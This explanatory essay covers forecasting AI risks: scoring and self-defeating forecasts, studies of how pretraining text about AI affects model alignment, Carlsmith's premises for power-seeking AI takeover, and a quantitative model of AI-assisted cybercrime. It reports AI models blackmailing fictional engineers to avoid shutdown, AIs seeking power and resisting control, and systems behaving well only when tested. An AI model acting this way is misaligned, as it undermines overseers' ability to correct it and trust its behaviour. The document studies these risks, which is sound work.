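# Forecasting the Risks of Advanced AI, and Checking the Forecasts When People Act on Them

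## What a risk forecast is, and what happens when people act on it

A risk forecast gives the probability of a harmful event, or a range for the amount of harm, over a stated period. Public bodies have relied on such forecasts for decades to deal with epidemics, climate change and nuclear reactors. Researchers now also forecast the risks of advanced AI, such as the chance that criminals will commit more fraud with a language model's help or that AI systems will escape human control. Some researchers break an event into causal steps and assign a probability to each. Others ask experts or extrapolate from a measured trend.

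Forecasts of this kind are hard to check. Catastrophes are rare, so there are few outcomes to compare the forecasts with. A forecast of harm may also lead people to prevent the harm, which makes the forecast look wrong. Rain forecasts are easier to check because rain is common and forecasting it doesn't affect whether it falls.

### Terms

Strictly, a forecast is a probability or range for what will happen, averaged over everything people may do. For example, someone might forecast a 10% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid by 2030. That 10% already includes a guess about how hard the grid's operators will work to stop such an attack. A conditional forecast is a probability for what will happen if a stated condition holds. The same person might put the chance at 4% if the law requires operators to isolate their control systems.

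A scenario projection is a model's output for one assumed set of conditions, with no claim that those conditions will occur. For example, an economist might project AI-assisted fraud losses up to 2030 on the assumption that banks change nothing. Readers easily mistake such a curve for a forecast and judge it wrong when the banks do change something. "Risk estimate" is a looser term for any figure that gives the likelihood or expected size of a specified harm, such as an extra £200 million a year in losses from AI-written phishing emails. The figure may be based on a forecast or a projection, and readers have to find out which.

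Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred questions about whether some AI model will pass a test by a certain date, the model will pass in about 70 of them. Nobody can make this comparison for the largest questions about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that no forecast of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) has yet come due, and that good calibration on short-term, precisely worded questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

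Subject experts and superforecasters supply most of the judgement in risk forecasts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge and combining them. For example, organisers might ask ten virologists how likely a novice with a chatbot is to grow a virus, let them discuss their answers, and pool the revised figures. A superforecaster is a generalist whose forecasts on short-run questions have been unusually accurate, such as someone who did well on elections and wars and now estimates when AI agents will run a company's accounts. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for giving AI researchers' forecasts about general AI more or less weight than those of superforecasters.

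### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a single probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The score is (f − y)², where f is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

Suppose that a forecaster believes the true probability to be p and is free to state any f. The expected score is then

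p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain f, so the forecaster can reduce only the first, which is zero when f = p. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. The derivation assumes that the forecast does not change p.

Even when forecasters are honest and scored with a proper scoring rule, their forecasts can be hard to check once people act. Suppose two forecasters assess a new AI system before its release. Forecaster A gives a 60% risk of catastrophe if nobody acts and 5% if the government imposes strict controls. Forecaster B gives 5% either way. The government imposes the controls and no catastrophe follows. Both forecasters gave this outcome a 95% probability, so both earn a Brier score of 0.0025, and nobody can tell from the record which of them understood the system.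 A hundred repetitions would not help if the government acted every time. One release without controls would help a little. If no catastrophe followed, the result would favour B by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. But if A is right, that test carries a 60% risk of catastrophe.

The disagreement matters for policy because A thinks the controls reduce the risk by 55 percentage points and B thinks they don't reduce it at all. A critic who forgets that A's 60% warning was conditional will score A unfairly, giving A a penalty of 0.36, which is 144 times B's.

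### When the forecast moves the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern denied that anyone could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. An authoritative, widely read forecast changes what firms and buyers do, and so changes the result it was meant to predict. Morgenstern held that this necessarily invalidated economic forecasts, and he thought the same of predictions about social events in general, but not about natural ones.

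Performative prediction is the modern technical name for any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a borrower as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the payments harder to meet, and the borrower defaults. A forecast that comes true because people act on it is called self-fulfilling. A self-defeating forecast fails because people act on it, as when a hospital's model marks a patient as likely to return, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well.

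What could it mean for such a forecast to be correct? Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a definition. A forecast F of an outcome Y is correct if

F = P(Y | do(F)),

that is, if F equals the distribution of outcomes that publishing F causes. The symbol do() comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and marks an intervention. P(Y | do(F)) is the distribution of Y if someone publishes F, whatever the reasons. The ordinary expression P(Y | F) is the distribution of Y in those cases where F happened to appear, and the two can differ widely. If a laboratory issues alarming forecasts mainly about its most dangerous models, accidents may be common after alarming forecasts even though each forecast reduced the danger. The ordinary probability mixes the effect of the forecast with the reasons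 for issuing it.

For a yes-or-no event the forecast is a single number f, and R(f) can stand for the risk that follows once f is public. Suppose that people respond smoothly to warnings, so that

R(f) = 0.30 − 0.25f.

Suppose the risk is 30% if the forecast is zero, and falls linearly to 5% as the forecast rises to 100%, because people who are more frightened do more to reduce it. Publishing a forecast of 30% then lowers the risk to 22.5%. If the forecaster corrects the forecast to 22.5%, people relax a little and the risk rises to 24.4%. Correcting it again, to 24.4%, brings the risk to 23.9%. The corrections converge on the forecast f that equals the risk it produces, where f = 0.30 − 0.25f, which gives f = 24%.

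Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern in 1954 with a general version of this argument. They showed that a self-consistent public forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a very small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The proof for a single probability uses the difference R(f) − f. This difference is at least zero at f = 0, because a risk cannot be negative, and at most zero at f = 1, because a risk cannot exceed 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some f from 0 to 1, where R(f) = f.

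This refutes the claim of impossibility in principle, but the forecaster still doesn't know R. Nobody has measured how governments and companies would respond to each possible forecast of an unprecedented AI catastrophe. The self-consistent forecast is also not the most useful one to publish. In the smooth example, 24% is the accurate figure, but publishing 60% would bring the risk down to 15%, which gives the forecaster a humane reason to exaggerate. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests, without data, that climate scientists sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers because they fear a forecast accounting for society's response would weaken that response.

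The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives the forecaster a selfish reason to overstate the risk. John McCarthy stated in 1956 the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event, which doesn't hold in the smooth example. There, an accurate forecast of 24% has an expected score of 0.1824, while publishing 28% lowers the risk to 23% and has an expected score of 0.1796. The lower risk is easier to predict, and here that gain outweighs the penalty for being five points too high.

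Continuity can fail when people act by rule. With forecaster A's figures, suppose that the government imposes controls if and only if the published forecast is 20% or higher. The risk is then 60% after any forecast below 20%, because there are no controls, and 5% after any forecast of 20% or more. No forecast matches the risk that it causes, so the forecaster will be wrong whatever they publish.

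A reader commenting under the essay objects that such cases are unusual, and that quantities like degrees of warming respond smoothly enough for a consistent forecast to exist. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders seldom know a government's exact threshold. Suppose the chance of controls rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 15% to 100% at 25%. A consistent forecast then exists at about 22%, but the response around it is so steep that publishing 23% results in a risk of only 16%. Forecasters may therefore lack the skill to find a consistent forecast even when one exists.

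Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite problem: more than one can be correct. Suppose any forecast of 50% or more sets off a race between companies that raises the risk to 70%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 10%. Forecasts of 70% and 10% would then both be accurate if published, and the forecaster may get credit for foresight when the forecast itself caused the result.

### Conditioning on the response

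One solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each response people might make. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified case from Covid-19, in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and many infections occur if and only if there is no distancing. No single probability is correct, because a forecast above one half leads officials to prevent the infections and any other forecast does not. But a forecast that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it is correct whichever course the officials choose.

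Write A for the response. The pair works because, once one knows A, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance, and their Theorem 1 links it to causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If knowing A blocks every connection between F and Y in the diagram, the property holds and a correct conditional forecast exists. If any connection stays open, at least one causal model that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast, though others may have one.

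The forecast must therefore affect the outcome only through people's response to it, and the forecaster must account for anything that influences both the response and the outcome.

Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and officials hold secret test results that show which it is. Without controls, a dangerous model causes a catastrophe 60% of the time and a harmless one never does. The officials ignore the results unless the public forecast puts the probability of a catastrophe without controls above 10%. If it does, they read the results and impose controls only if the model is dangerous.

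A conditional forecast can become self-defeating when officials act on it. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 30% risk of catastrophe without controls, the average of 60% for dangerous models and zero for harmless ones. The officials respond by reading their test results and leaving only harmless models uncontrolled, so the catastrophe rate among uncontrolled models drops to zero. When the forecaster revises the figure to zero, the officials stop reading the results, dangerous models go uncontrolled again, and the rate returns to 30%. A model's danger affects both the officials' decision and the outcome, so a decision to leave it uncontrolled is evidence about its danger, and the strength of that evidence depends on the published forecast.

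A forecaster who knew the test results could add them to the condition and give 60% for a dangerous model without controls and zero for a harmless one. Those figures would stay the same. A forecaster who did not know the results could instead estimate how often catastrophe would follow if someone withheld controls from all models regardless of the tests. That estimate is 30% throughout, but the models that officials choose to leave without controls are not a representative sample for checking it.

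Even a forecast-invariant forecast is tested only in part. Boeken and colleagues distinguish observational correctness, which concerns responses that can occur once the forecast is published, from counterfactual correctness, which concerns responses that cannot. If the government is sure to impose controls, forecasters A and B can both be observationally correct even if one is badly wrong about what would happen without controls. Scoring rules that reward honesty in ordinary forecasts can also fail to reward it in conditional ones.

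Conditional forecasts are still more useful to decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

### How forecasts reach AI systems

Forecasts of AI risk can affect how AI develops, because governments and developers may respond to a warning with new rules, more testing or a delay. Much of the disagreement over the size of the risk may come from different guesses about these responses. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some people expect heavy spending on safety or strict regulation, others expect neither, and few state their assumption. It uses Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how far society will adapt to a danger.

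The form of the decision matters as well as its direction. The 20% example was insoluble because the decision depended on whether the forecast itself crossed a threshold. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. These triggers are also thresholds, but they depend on measured performance, so a forecaster cannot set them off just by publishing a number.

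Forecasts also influence funding, and this can have the opposite effect. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts of progress attract funding and talent and so may speed up the development they predict, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Their historical example is Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips. The semiconductor industry's association based its technology roadmaps on it, and firms planned their research to keep up. Moore said in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since everyone in the industry knew that a firm that didn't keep pace with it would fall behind. A forecast of rapid AI progress may both attract investors and alarm regulators, so it is uncertain whether the net effect would be to speed up development or slow it down.

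Forecasts also become part of the text that language models learn from. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict huge quantities of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The web text includes forecasts, research papers and novels in which AI systems deceive or overpower people, and a model that learns from them might treat such conduct as normal for an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

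In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They compared four models that were trained on different text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model received ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds. The remaining two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including mock research papers, news stories and film plots. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations taking the misaligned course in one model's set and the aligned course in the other's.

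The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. One of these texts was a forecast, *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. It contains an AI system that plans to make its successor loyal to itself, and the matching question asks the tested model how it would design a successor of its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect spread further. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

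| Training text | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AIs changed behavior far more than documents about misaligned ones. The misaligned-AI documents raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on the questions they covered and did not raise it on the rest. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned-AI documents chose badly 9% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on misaligned-AI documents behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one, which is the opposite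 of a self-fulfilling prophecy. However, Tice and colleagues did produce lasting increases in misalignment when they added the documents in other ways.

The best evidence that existing talk about AI does harm is therefore the drop from 40% to 22% on the held-out questions for the model trained on very little of it. But the blocked terms flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and the filtering also removed neutral and favourable discussion. It is unknown how much of the drop came from removing gloomy text, and even less is known about how much came from removing forecasts. The researchers could do only one training run for each condition, and their models were well behind the leading ones. The questions also asked for a choice between two written options, which is better evidence of a model's leanings than of how it would act.

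Work on larger models has given mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, trained separate copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents of each kind from the same collection. The copies then received training in reasoning but no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the original study. On most tests of ordinary chat, the two copies behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make the subject of alignment more salient to a model.

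Anthropic's researchers reached a more favourable view of the method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers now think that safety training left gaps, and that in those gaps the model reverted to the way AIs behave in its pretraining text, most likely in science fiction. In one test the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour. Training on a larger set, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two companies used different documents and post-training, so their findings need not conflict.

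None of these experiments varied the number of risk forecasts in the training text, and the effect of forecasts alone may be tiny. If the effect is real, though, it makes conditioning harder to use as a remedy. A forecast conditioned only on a government policy can still affect the outcome through investors' money and the text that models learn from, whatever the government decides. To rule out those effects, the forecaster would have to write something like "if the controls become law, spending stays at this year's level, and developers keep this forecast out of their training data". Each added condition makes it less likely that all of them will be met, and the forecast can be checked only if they are.

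## Carlsmith's chain of premises for AI takeover

Forecasters often split a complicated event into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The best-known attempt to do this for an AI takeover is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such a takeover by 2070 at about 5%. He roughly defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

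Power is useful for almost any goal. The worry behind the estimate is that an AI system that plans well and has the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy (65%).
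2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build systems that do, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
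6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own view of AI progress and on his colleagues' research. His main doubt about the second was that collections of specialised programs might do the work without any one system that plans and understands power. He uses "incentives" broadly. If customers want tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables. On the third premise, he thought current methods were concerning because developers select systems by their measurable behaviour and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But he also thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might solve much of the problem.

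Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall probability to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises.

### The superforecasters' estimates

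Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting projects with superforecasters, later asked a group of them to estimate the probabilities of the same premises, with funding from Open Philanthropy. In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, wrote reviews and gave estimates on their own. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they and other superforecasters could challenge one another, and everyone could revise their estimates one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters' figures below are medians, except for the products, which are simple arithmetic.

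| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
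| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability they stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they were far more optimistic than he was about what would follow. If the first three premises are true, their medians imply a 0.5% chance that the other three are too, compared with 25% from Carlsmith's figures. The largest proportional gap is on the fifth premise, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%.

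Part of the disagreement may come from how people interpreted the terms. One forecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness", Carlsmith's term for an understanding of power, could mean two things. The group also gave an 80% chance that the systems in the first premise will be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist by then. Carlsmith doubted that the two thresholds differ enough to explain the gap. He saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the sixth premise, which is largely a moral question about how bad a future run by AI systems would be.

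Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little. He reasoned that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, so lower ones should make him less worried. He did not lower it further because the written reviews had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people rate the risk lower than he does. Similar disagreements between groups appear in tournaments on extinction risk.

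### Do long chains understate the risk?

Critics of estimates like Carlsmith's say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces a number that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Part of the objection is that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every added step pulls the total down. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the total is 53%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each step 80% gets 26%.

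Forecasters may also underestimate how much the earlier steps, if they happened, should raise their estimates for the later ones. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that three things must go wrong for a catastrophe. Each goes wrong 80% of the time if control is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. Before anything happens, each failure has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But once the first failure has happened, control is probably hard, and the probability of the second rises to 68%. After two failures, the probability of the third rises to about 76%. The correct total is therefore 26%, about twice the 12.5% estimate.

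Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle they already include this learning, and multiplying them is correct. In practice, people may not be able to estimate conditional probabilities well enough. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he was used to the six-premise version and had tried to make his answers consistent. He also pointed out that a short chain can hide how many things must happen.

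The superforecasters were asked about this problem directly, but their answers were inconclusive. In the first round, their overall probability was a third of the product of their medians. After discussion, it was five times the product, as the critics would expect. Neither comparison measures the bias, because the group's membership changed between rounds and medians need not multiply to the overall probability even when every forecaster is consistent. Some individuals were very inconsistent. One gave six probabilities that multiply to about 0.4% but an overall probability of 15%.

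A chain of premises can also give a high total. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, used three premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). His figures of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to 77%. He thought even this was a little low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy, but that the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% must reflect real disagreement about AI. That seems right, because a modest bias at each step could not easily explain a fifteenfold difference.

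Another objection is that the chain leaves out some routes to AI takeover. For example, a developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith agreed that these omissions made the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two. His estimate also excluded catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI. But listing more routes can bias an estimate upward. A forecaster who thinks of twenty routes and gives each 2%, because 2% sounds small, will arrive at a large total risk without much evidence for any of them.

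Halving the probability of any one of Carlsmith's premises halves the total, to 2.6%. Only the third and fifth probabilities can be doubled, because the others are already above 50%. Doubling either gives a total of 10.3%, and doubling both gives 20.6%. Making the first premise certain would raise the total only to 7.9%. When two people disagree about the total, the first places to look are therefore their views on how hard safe systems are to build and on whether people will contain the unsafe ones.

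### Human responses inside the chain

Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the fifth premise already includes a guess about how people will respond. After a trillion dollars of damage, governments might ban some systems, companies might recall products, and researchers might find a way to fix the fault. The estimate averages over cases where people do these things well and cases where they don't.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fifth premise has a 20% probability if there is a strong response and 60% if there is not, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 40%, but the total risk is 2.6% with a strong response and 7.7% without one. A government can use these conditional forecasts to see how much a strong response would reduce the risk, which it can't learn from the 5% alone. A forecaster who thinks a response would make no difference could also give 40% for the premise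 and 5% overall, and so publish the same number as one who thinks a strong response would lower the risk by about five percentage points.

If s is the probability of a strong response, the total is

0.128 × (0.6 − 0.4s),

where 0.128 is the product of the other five premises. A forecast that alarmed people enough to raise s from 50% to 75% would lower the risk from 5.1% to 3.9%. The published 5% would then be slightly self-defeating.

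The 20% and 60% must describe the effect of a response. Carlsmith thinks that the most frightening failures could provoke the most extreme measures. Strong responses might therefore be most common in the most dangerous situations, which would make them look useless in a simple comparison.

People also intervene earlier in the chain. Carlsmith doubts the third premise partly because regulation, liability and public anger would make untrustworthy systems less attractive to use. In giving the fourth premise 65%, he allows for "warning shots", smaller failures in weaker systems that alert people before a very costly one. A society that responds well to warning shots would probably also respond well later. If the fourth premise is 50% likely in such a society and 80% likely in a careless one, and the figures for the fifth are unchanged, the total is 2.0% for the responsive society and 9.5% for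 the careless one. Splitting only the fifth premise therefore understates how much the response matters.

Carlsmith gives mixed examples of how much warnings change what societies do. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and societies have largely avoided human cloning. But although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He also expects warnings to become rarer as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would notice.

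### Which premises can be tested

Researchers can test the first two premises without waiting for a disaster, by measuring what AI systems can do and watching what developers build. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks on computers, so Carlsmith's doubt about the demand for planning systems seems less justified than it did in 2021. These products are weaker evidence about whether the systems understand power in the sense he meant.

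The third premise is partly testable, and the blackmail tests on Anthropic's Claude 4 models, described in the previous section, are recent evidence about it. Safety training had not removed a tendency to resist human control, which supports the premise. But testing revealed the problem, and further training made the blackmail much rarer, which fits Carlsmith's expectation that ordinary tests would catch many such faults before release.

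The lower rate does not prove that the underlying problem is smaller. Carlsmith warns that a system punished for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Researchers can separately investigate a related claim, listed in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. If a system knows this, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

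Researchers can look for small versions of the failures described in the fourth premise, but only enormous damage would confirm the premise itself. Each failure that people contain is some evidence against the fifth premise, though mainly for systems of similar ability. Only the catastrophe itself could confirm the fifth premise. No observation could settle the moral question in the sixth.

Testing the first four premises would do little to settle the dispute between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Carlsmith's figures put the probability of all four being true at 13.5%, and the superforecasters' final medians put it at 10.4%. If all four came true, the result would favour his forecast by only 1.3 to 1. He would then put the remaining risk of existential catastrophe at 38%, and the superforecasters would put it at 2%.

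## A causal model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Unlike Carlsmith, who had no past AI takeovers to learn from, forecasters of cybercrime have many past attacks to study. They can split an attack into steps, estimate from past cases how often each step succeeds, and then estimate how much AI would help. The research organisation SaferAI has made one of the first systematic attempts to do this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of attack.

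The method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which applies the same approach to failures of engineered systems. Engineers first used it on a large scale in a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. It works best when they can list the possible failures in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is hard for AI systems, which people use for many purposes in many settings. The paper describes an adaptation by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors work through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, then estimate broad bands of risk rather than exact probabilities. SaferAI's team instead modeled a few specific attacks in detail and estimated the harm in dollars.

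### The six steps

1. Choose the scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories that the team considered allow 560 combinations. They kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and favoured attacks that are already common and that AI could plausibly make worse.
2. Build a model of each scenario. The expected annual harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The team splits the probability of success into steps and assumes that an attack fails if any step fails.
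3. Estimate the baseline, which is the harm when attackers get no real help from AI. The data came from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the press, and mostly covered years before criminals widely used AI. A specialist reviewed each model. As a test, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability. The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty.
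5. Estimate the uplift. For each factor in the model, experts estimate its value if attackers had an AI system that could do every task up to a given level of difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by computer simulation to get a range for the total annual harm.

The fourth step makes the models reusable. When a new AI system comes out, anyone can use its benchmark scores to find the estimated harm without consulting the experts again. But the scores are only indirect evidence. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing, so the experts had to guess that ability from an AI system's technical skill.

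### From expert judgement to a range of losses

For the fifth step, the team used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a form of expert elicitation. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss their reasons as a group and privately revise their estimates. The organisers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to make them less overconfident than asking everyone for, say, a 90% range.

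The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The model has ten factors and the team used five difficulty levels, so each expert had to produce 50 sets of figures in each of two rounds. Superforecasters led the discussion. To save effort, the team did not ask about uplift for steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

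The next task is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, the team uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at x is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1).

The numbers a and b set the position and width of a Beta distribution. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 60%, and the expert is 80% confident that the true value lies between 40% and 76%. A Beta distribution with a = 7 and b = 5 fits these answers well. It peaks at 60% and has a mean of 58%.

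Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit. For these the team uses a stretched version called the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If the fitted curve for the damage per attack runs from $50,000 to $600,000 and peaks at $100,000, the mean is $175,000. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would understate the expected loss, because best guesses leave out the long upper tail.

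Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. Each repetition draws all its values from the same expert because an expert's estimates of different factors may be related. For example, someone who thinks AI will attract many new attackers may also think it will make them more successful.

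The resulting spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual losses, not how much losses would vary from year to year by chance. If a few enormous attacks cause much of the harm, experts asked about averages may fail to allow for them. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented, and the three steps could belong to any kind of attack.

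| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of completing step 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of completing step 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of completing step 3 | 50% | 60% |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $110,000 |

If the steps are independent, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time without AI (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) and 18% of the time with it (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6). Annual losses rise from $20 million to $59.4 million. No single factor has doubled, but the total has almost tripled, because

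1.2 × 1.25 × 1.8 × 1.1 = 2.97.

Steps are rarely independent, since a company that is careless about one kind of protection is often careless about others. Suppose that half the targets have weak defences and half have strong ones. Without AI, the three steps succeed 80%, 60% and 80% of the time against weak targets, and each succeeds 20% of the time against strong ones. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 50%. But attackers now succeed against 38.4% of weak targets and 0.8% of strong ones, or 19.6% overall, and losses are $39.2 million.

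Suppose that with AI, the chances of success at the three steps are 90%, 70% and 90% against weak targets, and 30% at each step against strong ones. The averages again match the table. The overall success rate is 29.7% and losses are $98 million, 2.5 times the figure without AI. In this example, assuming independence understates the losses and overstates the effect of AI.

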